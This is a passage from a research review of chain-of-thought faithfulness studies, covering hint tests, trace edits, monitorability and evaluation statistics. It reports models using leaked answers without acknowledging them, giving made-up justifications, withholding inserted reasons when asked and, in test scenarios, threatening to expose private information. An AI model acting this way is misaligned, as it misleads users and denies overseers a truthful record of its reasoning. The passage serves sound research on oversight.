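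All these hints appear in the user's message. An AI agent may instead come across a hint in an email or document it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using hints about a user's preferences, such as their political views. All 15 open-weight models they tested were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the hint came from a tool or when the model had to infer the preference.

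### Problems without answer options

A list of options gives a model information about the answer and makes chance matches likely. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) instead used 100 free-answer problems from each of four datasets. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are not reasoning models, and told them to write out their steps before answering.

In one version of the hint, a professor gives the answer. In another, a line marked as restricted data contains the answer and a reminder for a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model. Each wrong hint is the right answer multiplied by a random number, plus or minus up to 100.

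Marioriyad and colleagues calculate accuracy only over valid responses (those in the required format). The fourth column converts that accuracy into the number of valid, correct responses out of all 100 problems.

| Model and hint | Valid responses | Accuracy among valid | Correct out of 100 | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no hint | 97 | 17.5% | 17 | – |
| GPT-4o, professor, right | 96 | 47.9% | 46 | 4.2% |
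| GPT-4o, leaked, right | 96 | 70.8% | 68 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o, leaked, wrong | 90 | 10.0% | 9 | 1.1% |
| Gemini, no hint | 73 | 68.5% | 50 | – |
| Gemini, professor, right | 71 | 94.4% | 67 | 0.0% |
| Gemini, leaked, right | 53 | 92.5% | 49 | 5.7% |
| Gemini, professor, wrong | 35 | 62.9% | 22 | 25.7% |
| Gemini, leaked, wrong | 36 | 61.1% | 22 | 27.8% |

GPT-4o solved 17 problems unaided and 68 with the leaked answer, so the hint must have changed the outcome on at least 51. Competition answers are hard to guess, so chance can't explain a rise of that size. GPT-4o's written steps acknowledged the hint in only three responses. That count covers all valid responses, including those where the hint made no difference, so GPT-4o acknowledged at most 6% of the hints that helped it. When the hint helped, its steps must usually have presented a derivation that it could not have completed without the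 leaked answer.

Gemini's results are harder to interpret because so many of its responses were invalid. With the leaked answer, its accuracy among valid responses rose from 68.5% to 92.5%, but it gave fewer valid responses, and the number of correct ones fell from 50 to 49. With a wrong hint from the professor, accuracy among valid responses fell by only about 6 points, but the number of correct ones fell from 50 to 22. Marioriyad and colleagues call the decline on AIME moderate, which is true only if you exclude invalid responses. They limited responses to 3,000 tokens, so perhaps Gemini often reached that limit while reconciling the hint with its own working. The problems it finished were probably easier than average, which would inflate its accuracy.

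Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether GPT-4o followed wrong hints. It failed most of the problems without hints, so it could have copied the wrong leaked answer nearly every time and lost only 17 correct answers. Counting how often its answer matched the leaked one would show whether it followed the hints, but Marioriyad and colleagues report only accuracy.

In other versions of the hint, the professor gives an arithmetic expression that evaluates to the answer. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, Gemini acknowledged the professor's hint 11% of the time when it was the right answer and 92% of the time when it was an expression with two operations. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that complex hints push models to be more explicit. A simpler explanation is that a model can copy a number without mentioning it but has to evaluate an expression before using it, and writing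 out that calculation counts as engaging with the hint. If so, the high rate shows only that the model wrote out its arithmetic.

At least one of these older models, Gemini, shows the same difference between right and wrong hints as the thirty models in the replication. On GSM-Hard, Gemini mentioned the professor's answer 11% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. These rates aren't limited to responses that followed the hint, so some of the mentions may have come from responses that rejected it. GPT-4o never mentioned the professor's answer on that dataset, whether it was right or wrong.

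### What the final answer leaves out

Most users read only the final answer, so they may not see a mention of the hint in the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords separately in the traces and answer texts of the 12 open-weight models, using the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer.

| Where the keywords appear | Cases | Share |
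|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer text | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer text only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The answer text mentioned the hint in only 37% of the cases where the trace did, though the trace almost always mentioned it when the answer text did. In *Lie to Me*, Young averages the rates for the 12 models and finds that about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answer texts mention the hint. Young concludes that models systematically suppress mention of the hint in their answers.

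The counts don't justify the word "suppress", which implies that the models single out the hint for removal. In most of the cases with a heavy mismatch, the answer text was just a letter, such as "C". The prompt had asked the model to select exactly one answer. A bare letter leaves out the anatomy or physics behind the answer as well as the hint. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its answer text, but it seldom explained its answers at all. A fairer test would ask for an explanation and count only the responses that give one.

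The keywords also exaggerate the difference for some hints. A trace counts as mentioning the earlier answer if it contains the word "consistent", and as mentioning the metadata if it contains "source". Both are common words that could appear in a trace of several thousand tokens without referring to the hint, and they are much less likely to appear in a short answer. This may partly explain why the earlier-answer hint had the highest share of trace-only mentions, 72.2%. The keywords for unauthorized access, such as "unauthorized" and "stolen", are more distinctive, and 62.7% of those cases still had a mention only in the trace, so the difference is real even if its size is uncertain.

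About 6.5% of responses also reached the output limit, which may have cut off a mention of the hint in the answer text. Young estimates that this changed the overall trace-only share by at most about 3 percentage points.

The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. DeepSeek-R1, at 23.7%, often mentioned the hint in its answer. In one case, it answered that a professor's emphasis on option D overrode an inconsistency it had found. It still followed the professor on 328 of 498 questions, but a user who reads that explanation can see that the answer rests on someone's authority and decide whether to trust it.

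Young also read more than 60 cases closely, and some are more troubling than answers that give only a letter. In one, the question was about urinary catheters in diabetic patients and the hint pointed to the wrong option, D. R1's trace contained an argument for option B, that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth. Its answer text instead gave an argument for D that appeared nowhere in the trace, that diluted urine leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. A user would see a plausible medical argument and no sign that the answer came from a hint, whereas a user given only a letter would at least know that no reason had been given.

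## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

When a hint changes a model's answer but the trace leaves out the hint, researchers often conclude that the trace is unfaithful. One example is the trace that multiplies 3 by 60 to get James's weekly total and leaves out the professor who suggested 180. Calling it unfaithful assumes that a faithful trace includes everything that affected the answer. Without that assumption, the omission has at least three possible explanations.

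The trace is false if the model took 180 from the professor and then wrote a multiplication that played no part in its choice. It is true but incomplete if the model relied on its multiplication but wasn't sure whether to multiply again by the three sessions, and the professor's opinion persuaded it not to. A third possibility is that the hint altered the steps that produced the answer. After reading "180", the model may have overlooked the three sessions, calculated 3 × 60 and reported the result. The trace would then leave out only why the model made the mistake.

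Changing the trace might separate these cases, but reading it can't, because its words could be identical in all three. If the model wrote the multiplication without using it, deleting it should leave the answer at 180. If the hint influenced the answer through the written steps, pasting those steps into a prompt without the hint should make 180 more likely.

A false trace also differs from a trace that contains a mistake. If a model relies on an invalid step, the trace accurately records bad reasoning. The trace is misleading if it presents as proof a step that the model could recognise as invalid. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by asking models to judge their own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 solutions that people had confirmed as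 clearly illogical, but also 40 of the other 56. The researchers infer that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. This is weak evidence, because there were so many false alarms and because spotting an error on rereading doesn't show that the model was aware of it while writing.

### Can a trace be faithful without mentioning the hint?

In their December 2025 paper, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a reasoning trace can fail a hint test because it is incomplete, not because it is unfaithful. A model's computation involves many components working at once, so any written account of it must leave things out. They tested three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B) on questions that require combining several facts, taken from OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy. The hints were a professor's opinion, metadata and black squares. In every combination,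 at least 80% of the traces for switched answers did not mention the hint. They then examined the models' reasoning in four other ways.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Replace the whole trace with "..." | The answer changed for over 20% of silent traces in many settings, and for 60% in one |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget one step, then ask for an answer without a trace | For Llama 3.2 3B, at least one step mattered in 50% or more of the silent traces that could be tested |
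| Repeated sampling | Draw many traces and look for one that mentions the hint | With 16 traces and the professor hint, about 90% for Gemma and under 50% for the others |
| Mediation | Paste a trace written with the hint into a prompt without it | With the professor hint, the hinted answer became more likely for every model and dataset |

The filler test is good evidence that some silent traces affect the answer. The hint was still in the prompt, so if the answer changed, the hint alone was not enough to produce the original one. But in most settings, most answers stayed the same. The unlearning test is more lenient, because a whole trace counts as faithful if one step is influential. It also tests the answer a model gives without writing anything, so it shows that the model uses the knowledge in a step, but not that the written step produced the answer.

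Repeated sampling is less convincing. If a model mentions the hint with probability $p$ in each trace, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it is

$$1-(1-p)^{16},$$

which reaches 90% when $p$ is only 13%. Someone who reads a single trace would then miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with more samples is inconsistent with a model that is only faithful at random, but this formula rises for any $p$ between 0 and 1. Their abstract also blames tight token limits for much of the silence, although the experiment drew more traces, not longer ones.

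The mediation test comes closest to separating the three explanations. Let $x$ be the prompt without the hint and $x_h$ the prompt with it, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces that the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c),$$

averaged over questions. The direct effect bypasses the trace and the indirect effect passes through it. Direct effects were generally larger for metadata, which simply states the answer, and indirect effects were larger for the black squares. However, a trace often ends by stating its conclusion. If $c_h$ ends with "so the answer is B", the model will probably choose B even if it invented everything before that sentence to justify B. A positive indirect effect therefore shows that the text of the trace carries the hint's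 influence, but not that the reasoning in it does.

Zaman and Srivastava also repeated parts of the study on a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Qwen's traces had a clear positive indirect effect on StrategyQA with the professor hint, but a negative one on both datasets with the metadata hint, where the traces made the hinted answer less likely. The judge that decided whether traces mentioned the hint was poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall. The filler and unlearning results held when the researchers kept only traces with none of the hint's words, so the judge's errors don't explain those results.

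In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that a hint can alter the reasoning steps. They ran a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model 100 times on each question, with and without a hint that gave a professor's wrong answer, and kept 40 questions on which the hint clearly worked. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They cut the trace off after every sentence, pasted each partial trace into a prompt without the hint, and had the model complete each one 100 times.

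The share of runs that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the pasted text grew, instead of jumping at one sentence. A stated conclusion at the end can't explain an increase that begins much earlier. Some increase was inevitable because every chosen trace ended in the hinted answer. The study also lacks a comparison with traces that reached the same wrong answer unprompted. But across the whole collection, hinted traces contained the word "wait" 30% less often, which suggests the hint made the model less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning".

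### The case for disclosing every influence

Calling a trace "incomplete" can understate the problem when it omits the hint. These tests count only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so the trace leaves out something known to have made the difference. Someone who reads the trace about James would wrongly expect the same answer without the professor.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, build a similar requirement into their definition. A faithful trace must be sufficient, which means that the answer can be predicted from it. It must be necessary, so that changing it changes the answer. And it must be complete, which they express as

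$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0.$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the trace and $A$ the answer, and $I$ measures how much the prompt adds to what the trace already reveals about the answer. A hint violates this condition if it affects the answer without leaving any sign in the trace. On this view, a seriously incomplete trace is unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true.

The definition still doesn't require a trace to mention every influence. If the professor's opinion led the model to leave out the three sessions, and the written multiplication then produced 180, the trace alone is enough to predict the answer and meets all three conditions. An auditor would still want to know about the opinion's effect. A trace that omits a decisive hint is therefore an inadequate record of what influenced the answer, but the omission doesn't prove that the written steps played no part in producing it.

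A trace is also less likely to omit an influence if the model has to write something down to use it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation group METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were too complex for the models to decipher without a trace. Of the 21,272 responses that used such clues, only three plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for deciphering it.

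That standard is deliberately relaxed. METR would accept a trace that falsely attributes a clue's numbers to a dream, provided that it shows the actual arithmetic. METR also used an unusual prompt that pushed models to rely on the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so. Dhoot's replication on 11 models, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), found that models silently followed simple hints but seldom followed hints that required computation. So the hints in most tests, which give the answer outright, are the kind that a trace is most likely to omit.

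### Editing the trace instead of the question

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, introduced tests that need no hint. The model they used had 175 billion parameters, predated reasoning models and wrote about four sentences of reasoning before each answer. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, replaced the reasoning with dots, or reworded the beginning. If cutting or corrupting the reasoning never changes the answer, the model had probably settled on the answer without it.

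The results varied greatly between tasks. Each score in this table is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers made the edit.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, cut short | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
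| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computation. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one, and Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often reason less faithfully. But if a model can already answer a school science question correctly, reasoning need not change its answer, and the reasons it gives can still be the true ones. The scores measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is only one part of faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent information about the model's real reasoning to check against.

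One of their examples shows how the mistake test can also underestimate how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. In a survey, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer for the share of people with at least four is 0.3 × 24% = 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The option nearest to 6% was 7.2%. If the model had chosen that, the test would have recorded no change, even though the altered step had determined the model's calculation.

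The scores also depend on where the answer appears in a trace. *CRoS* inserted one sentence revealing the answer at different positions and left the other steps unchanged. The score for cutting traces short ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, and the score for adding mistakes from 0.36 to 0.54. The measure proposed in *CRoS* varied much less in absolute terms, from 0.07 to 0.12, but its highest value was still about 70% above its lowest, compared with 50% for the score for adding mistakes.

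### Recovery, doubt and paraphrase

Reasoning models write much longer traces and often correct themselves, which changes what we can learn from editing a trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. They edited each model's own trace about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and sampled eight continuations.

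Two of the seven edits were benign: a correct step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. Two were neutral: random characters, and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were adversarial: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of a reasoning trace about another topic. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well.

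One problem asks for a two-digit number $N$ such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than $9N$. So $500 + N = 9N - 12$, and $N$ is 64. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation. Under the 2023 mistake test, the unchanged answer would be a sign that the model had ignored its reasoning. But the model corrected the mistake in writing, so the written reasoning may well have produced the answer.

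Such doubts became more common immediately after most edits, especially the neutral and adversarial ones. In unedited traces, a judge classified 15.3% of sentences as expressing doubt about earlier reasoning. After an edit, the share returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was also slightly more common in traces that recovered, but this is only a correlation. To test whether doubt helps recovery, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. When the edit was the start of an unrelated trace, 10% of the way through, the share of problems on which models recovered rose by about 20 points. For a wrong step at the same position, it rose by less than 1 point. Prompting doubt therefore helps most when a model has gone off topic. The gains elsewhere may be small partly because the models had little room to improve.

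Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the share stayed low, at 7.6%, after the model took over. Of the seven edits, paraphrasing also lowered accuracy most consistently. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that it removes the hesitations that lead a model to check its work, so the model continues in the same confident style. Most models wrote shorter traces afterwards, but two wrote traces more than three times as long.

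The explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding by Macar and colleagues that silent hints make "wait" less common. But paraphrasing replaced everything the model had written, while the other edits affected only the latest step, so the amount of unfamiliar text could be responsible instead. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised recovery by only 3 points. Testing a paraphrase that kept every expression of doubt would distinguish between the two explanations. Rewording did not cause this harm in 2023, perhaps because a four-sentence solution contains few doubts to remove.

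### Inserted decisions and the explanations that follow

On a mathematics problem, a model can check an edit to its reasoning trace and return to the correct answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) instead used requests for subjective top-five lists, which have no correct answer. They chose 50 requests for which the model listed one particular item almost every time. Next, they inserted text into the trace telling the model to leave that item out, with either an openly hostile reason or a mild, reasonable-sounding one. Finally, they asked the model why it had omitted the item.

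| Model | Fall in rate of expected item, hostile reason | Fall, mild reason | Disclosed hostile reason | Disclosed mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 points | 56.1 points | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.7 points | 92.7 points | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 points | 85.7 points | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the insertion, all three models included the item more than 99% of the time. The published range of 73 to 92 points applies only to the hostile reasons, and the range for the mild ones is 56 to 93. Both ranges show that text in a trace can control an answer. They don't show that ordinary reasoning has this much control, because the insertion was an explicit instruction to omit something.

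When asked, the models usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to represent a variety of fields. A response counted as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. R1's true rates may be higher, because the paper describes asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 edited runs, including those where the model still listed the item. R1 kept the item in 43.6% of runs with a mild reason. If none of those runs counted as disclosure, R1 disclosed the reason in about 63% of the runs where it omitted the item, not 35%. The same correction raises its rate for hostile reasons only from 5% to 7%.

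Hao and colleagues conclude that the models conceal the influence, citing an analysis of Qwen3-8B's activations, which partly matched patterns associated with sycophancy and dishonesty. But the analysis covers only one model and lacks a comparison with honest explanations of the same omissions. The low disclosure rates show that a model's later account of its answer can be badly wrong even when the cause is written in its own trace, but they don't show that the model intends to deceive.

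### Text that the model did not write

A language model generates each word from the text so far, and has no separate record of who wrote that text. If an inserted sentence is exactly what the model would have written, the model will continue as though it had written it. But most inserted sentences are ones the model would be unlikely to write at that point, and it may respond to their oddness. An edit may therefore have no effect because the inserted sentence was strange, even if the model's answer does depend on its own reasoning. A large effect can also mislead if the inserted sentence is more forceful than anything the model normally writes.

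Macar and colleagues measured this difference in test scenarios where models sometimes threaten to expose someone's private information. They inserted sentences meant to discourage the threat, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some came from people, other models or the same model in another context. They generated the others by rerunning the model from the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the desired meaning. The sentences taken from elsewhere had small and inconsistent effects on how often the model made the threat. The sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the threats.

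Models are nevertheless poor at reporting that someone has edited their traces. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Even when warned that an edit was possible, the models generally did only slightly better than chance, and often no better than chance when half the trace was missing. They were no better at detecting edits to their own traces than to other models' traces. When told that the researchers had inserted an irrelevant step, they located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step.

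These results make it less likely that models in such experiments recognize the test and change their behavior to suit it. Unnatural text is still a problem, because a model can respond differently to an odd sentence without concluding that someone tampered with it. Napa and colleagues couldn't test closed commercial models, because their interfaces don't let outsiders supply the start of a trace.

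Researchers can avoid inserting text by changing the model's internal activations instead. In a pilot study, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) replaced the activations at the positions of the trace with activations from a run without one. Answers often depended only weakly on the trace, especially in question answering. In some arithmetic and logic problems, short stretches of the trace did affect the answer. These differences between tasks broadly match those that Lanham and colleagues found. But replacing activations also puts the model in an unusual state, so this method doesn't entirely avoid the problem.

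### Detecting an influence is a separate matter

People who oversee a model may care less about whether its trace is faithful than about whether they can detect an improper influence on its answer. METR tested this by giving OpenAI's o3 a problem, a trace and an answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with simple clues, which the traces often didn't acknowledge. A trace can reveal that a clue was used if it reaches a difficult answer without properly deriving it. The test may have been easier than it looks, though, because the responses without clues came from problems that the models could sometimes solve, so o3 may have relied partly on how hard each problem was.

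In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues argued that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. They define monitorability as whether a given monitor can detect the behavior of interest. In their first case study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed code for security flaws. Removing an activation pattern linked to identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, even though it saw the code, the reasoning trace and the reference answer. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time.

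In their second case study, the same model followed an expert's wrong hint. GPT-5.4 correctly sorted all 22 test cases into changed and unchanged answers, but a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done the same, so this result isn't evidence about the trace. About 73% of the traces mentioned the expert. Li and colleagues tried seven times to find a specific place in the model where the hint took effect and failed each time, but they rightly don't treat this as proof that the traces are unfaithful.

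The first case is weaker evidence for their argument than the second. The comparison with random patterns fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.051$), and the jury's failure may only mean that the task was too hard for those models. The argument doesn't depend on either experiment, however, because a monitor can fail to interpret a faithful trace and can detect a copied answer even when the trace doesn't disclose the copying. Li and colleagues propose that researchers list each link between a model's computation, its trace, its answer and the monitor's verdict, and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their study of the expert's hint, they mark the link from trace to answer as assumed and say that controlled edits and truncation could test it.

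## Selection, scoring and chance: when a change in score misleads

Every test of an edit to a question or a trace compares two scores, which can differ even when the edit had no effect.

### Keeping only the questions a model has solved

Researchers often test edits only on questions that the model has already solved, because a model can't lose an ability it never had. But one correct answer doesn't show that a model solves a question reliably. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 questions and solves each of the other 50 on half of its attempts. On the first run it gets about 75 right, the 50 reliable questions and 25 of the others. If the researchers ask those 75 again unchanged, the model solves the 50 again but only about 12.5 of the 25, so its accuracy is 62.5/75, or 83%. The selection fixed the first score at 100%, so this looks like a fall of 17 points, which the researchers would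 blame on the edit if they had made one.

Testing a hint only on the 25 questions that the model failed has the opposite effect. The model would solve half of them on a second attempt, so a useless hint would seem to raise accuracy from 0% to 50%. The replication of the answer-hint tests therefore included a second attempt at such questions without a hint.

The remedy is to sample both versions repeatedly and to measure clean accuracy on runs that were not used to select the questions. In the example, fresh runs on the 75 clean questions would also average 83%, and the apparent effect would disappear. Keeping only questions that the model solves eight times out of eight would also reduce the apparent effect, to about 0.2 points here, but it would discard nearly all the questions that are difficult for the model, which may be the ones where an edit matters most.

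Even a strict filter can fail if the next step also favors large falls. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses problems with 100% clean accuracy and labels each one by its largest fall in accuracy across seven kinds of edit. A problem counts as "robust" if the largest fall is at most 10 points and "spurious" if it is at least 25. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, whatever the version, and gets eight attempts at each version. It has a 43% chance of a perfect clean score. If it gets one, it then has a 19% chance of missing at least two of the eight attempts on any one edit, which is a fall of at least 25 points. It has a 76% chance of doing so on at least one of the seven, so the problem would probably count as spurious although no edit had any effect. One of the seven edits also adds a contradiction, so the right response becomes "no solution". A model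 can miss the contradiction and fail that version even if it solved the original by sound reasoning.

### Comparing the same questions

Models usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from one model under identical conditions. The true difference is zero, so a method that finds a difference is faulty. A null test for edits would put the clean questions through the whole procedure twice and would have exposed the 17-point fall above.

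Researchers also need to know which individual answers changed. The model that got 80 of 100 clean questions right and 70 of the edited ones might have lost 12 correct answers and gained 2, or lost 30 and gained 20. McNemar's test leaves out the questions with the same result in both versions and calculates how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. This probability is about 1.3% for a split of 12 to 2, and about 20% for 30 to 20. The same drop in score is therefore fairly strong evidence of harm in the first case but weak evidence in the second.

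This test assumes that the questions are independent, which versions of one template are not. A model that misunderstands how a problem works will probably fail it whatever the names and numbers. If each template has $m$ versions and results on two versions of the same template have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ questions carry about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions, 50 from each of 100 templates, are worth about 196 independent ones. Ignoring this makes the margin of error far too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for both pairing and clustering, and *evalci* notes that clustered errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

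The dispute over GSM-Symbolic's main finding, that accuracy falls when only names and numbers change, is partly about sampling error. Mirzadeh and colleagues scored each model on 50 sets of 100 new questions and tested whether the average of those scores differed from the score on the original 100. They found a significant difference for nearly every model. The test treats the original score as exact, although a score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 4 points. Ivanova and colleagues raised this objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main argument.

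Długosz and colleagues instead gave each template its own difficulty and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates. In this analysis, only eight of 20 models had a significant change in score. With 20 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so some of the eight effects are probably real. But for five of those models, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, which makes it weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning. Two of those formats asked for a short program instead of a written solution.

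### A red herring that seemed to help

For *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) collected 1,737 puzzles from mock exams for Indian government jobs. They inserted one irrelevant sentence into three kinds of puzzle and tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Its accuracy fell by 3.08 points on seating arrangements and 3.87 on codes, but rose by 2.74 points on family relationships. They call the rise anomalous and suggest that the added sentence may have disrupted a brittle shortcut and forced the model to reason more robustly.

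The scores on the family puzzles are consistent with a total of 146 puzzles, which means that the model solved 62 without the extra sentence and 66 with it, a rise of four. Halder and colleagues don't report which answers changed, but the most favorable possibility is that four wrong answers became right and none became wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way 12.5% of the time. Any other combination of changes that gained four puzzles would be even weaker evidence of a real effect. Chance is therefore enough to explain the rise, and a model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, as this one was, varies a good deal between runs.

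The same scepticism applies to the falls in score. The fall on codes is about five puzzles out of 123. When all three kinds of puzzle are pooled, the fall is about 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if the two runs are treated as independent. The red herring may have lowered scores somewhat, but the data can't establish that it did.

Halder and colleagues also shuffled the order of the clues and report that accuracy on the family puzzles fell from 42.47% to 35.77%. No whole number of correct answers out of 146 gives 35.77%, so the shuffled score must leave out some puzzles or responses. If those were easier or harder than average, part of the change comes from comparing different sets.

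### When the judge makes mistakes

Researchers often use a language model to decide whether a response abstains or a trace acknowledges a hint. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes distort the result. Let $\theta$ be the true abstention rate, $q_1$ the chance that the judge recognises an abstention, and $q_0$ the chance that it recognises a response that doesn't abstain. On average, the judge reports a rate of

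$$r = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

A judge that correctly classifies 88% of abstentions and 88% of other responses is about as accurate as the one Tsvilodub and colleagues used to find mentions of missing information. If a model abstains on 20% of questions, this judge correctly counts 17.6% of all questions as abstentions and wrongly counts another 9.6% (12% of the remaining 80%), for a total of about 27%. If another model abstains on 60%, the judge reports about 58%, so the true gap of 40 points is measured as about 30.

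A judge can shrink a real difference between two models if its error rates are the same for both, but it can create a false one only if its error rates differ. Suppose two models both abstain on 20% of questions, but the second writes clearer answers, so the judge recognises 95% of its non-abstentions, compared with 88% for the first. The reported abstention rates are then 27% for the first model and 22% for the second. The same problem arises when an edit to the questions makes responses longer or more hesitant, since the judge may then make more mistakes on the edited version.

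Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

$$\theta = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

To use this correction, people must label a sample of responses so that researchers can estimate the two error rates, and those estimates add uncertainty. With 100 labelled abstentions and 100 labelled non-abstentions, the corrected estimate of 20% would have a margin of about 7 points either way, no matter how many responses the judge had graded.

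The correction also magnifies errors when the judge is weak, because the denominator becomes small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With the 88% judge, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes 1.3 points. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used to look for mentions of a hint found only 31% of them, so its denominator can't exceed 0.31, and a one-point error would become at least 3.2 points. When a judge is that weak, using a better one is more useful than correcting its results.

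### Changing only the presentation

Tests of distractors, like tests of hints, need a control. For distractors, this can be an edit that keeps all the relevant information and changes only the presentation, for instance by rewording the question, reordering its sentences or adding spaces. If accuracy falls by 6 points with a distractor and by 5 with a control edit of similar size, at most a small part of the 6-point fall comes from the distractor's content.

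*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) suggests that this comparison is often necessary. It found that which kind of presentation edit was used, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had only a minor effect on performance, and it concludes that such edits mostly act as different sources of noise. Results are harder to compare across studies because each team writes its own edits, and two programs that add "typos" may do very different amounts of damage. To address this, *perturber* (2026) provides a catalogue of 68 precisely defined edits.

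The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* contains some of the most extreme presentation edits. It applies 13 edits to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. One reverses the letters in every word, so that "James runs" becomes "semaJ snur". Others weave two problems together, or write the text into a grid that the reader must follow up one column and down the next. A program can reverse each edit exactly. The prompt explains how the model can reverse each one, except for the simplest, which inserts "not not" before some words.

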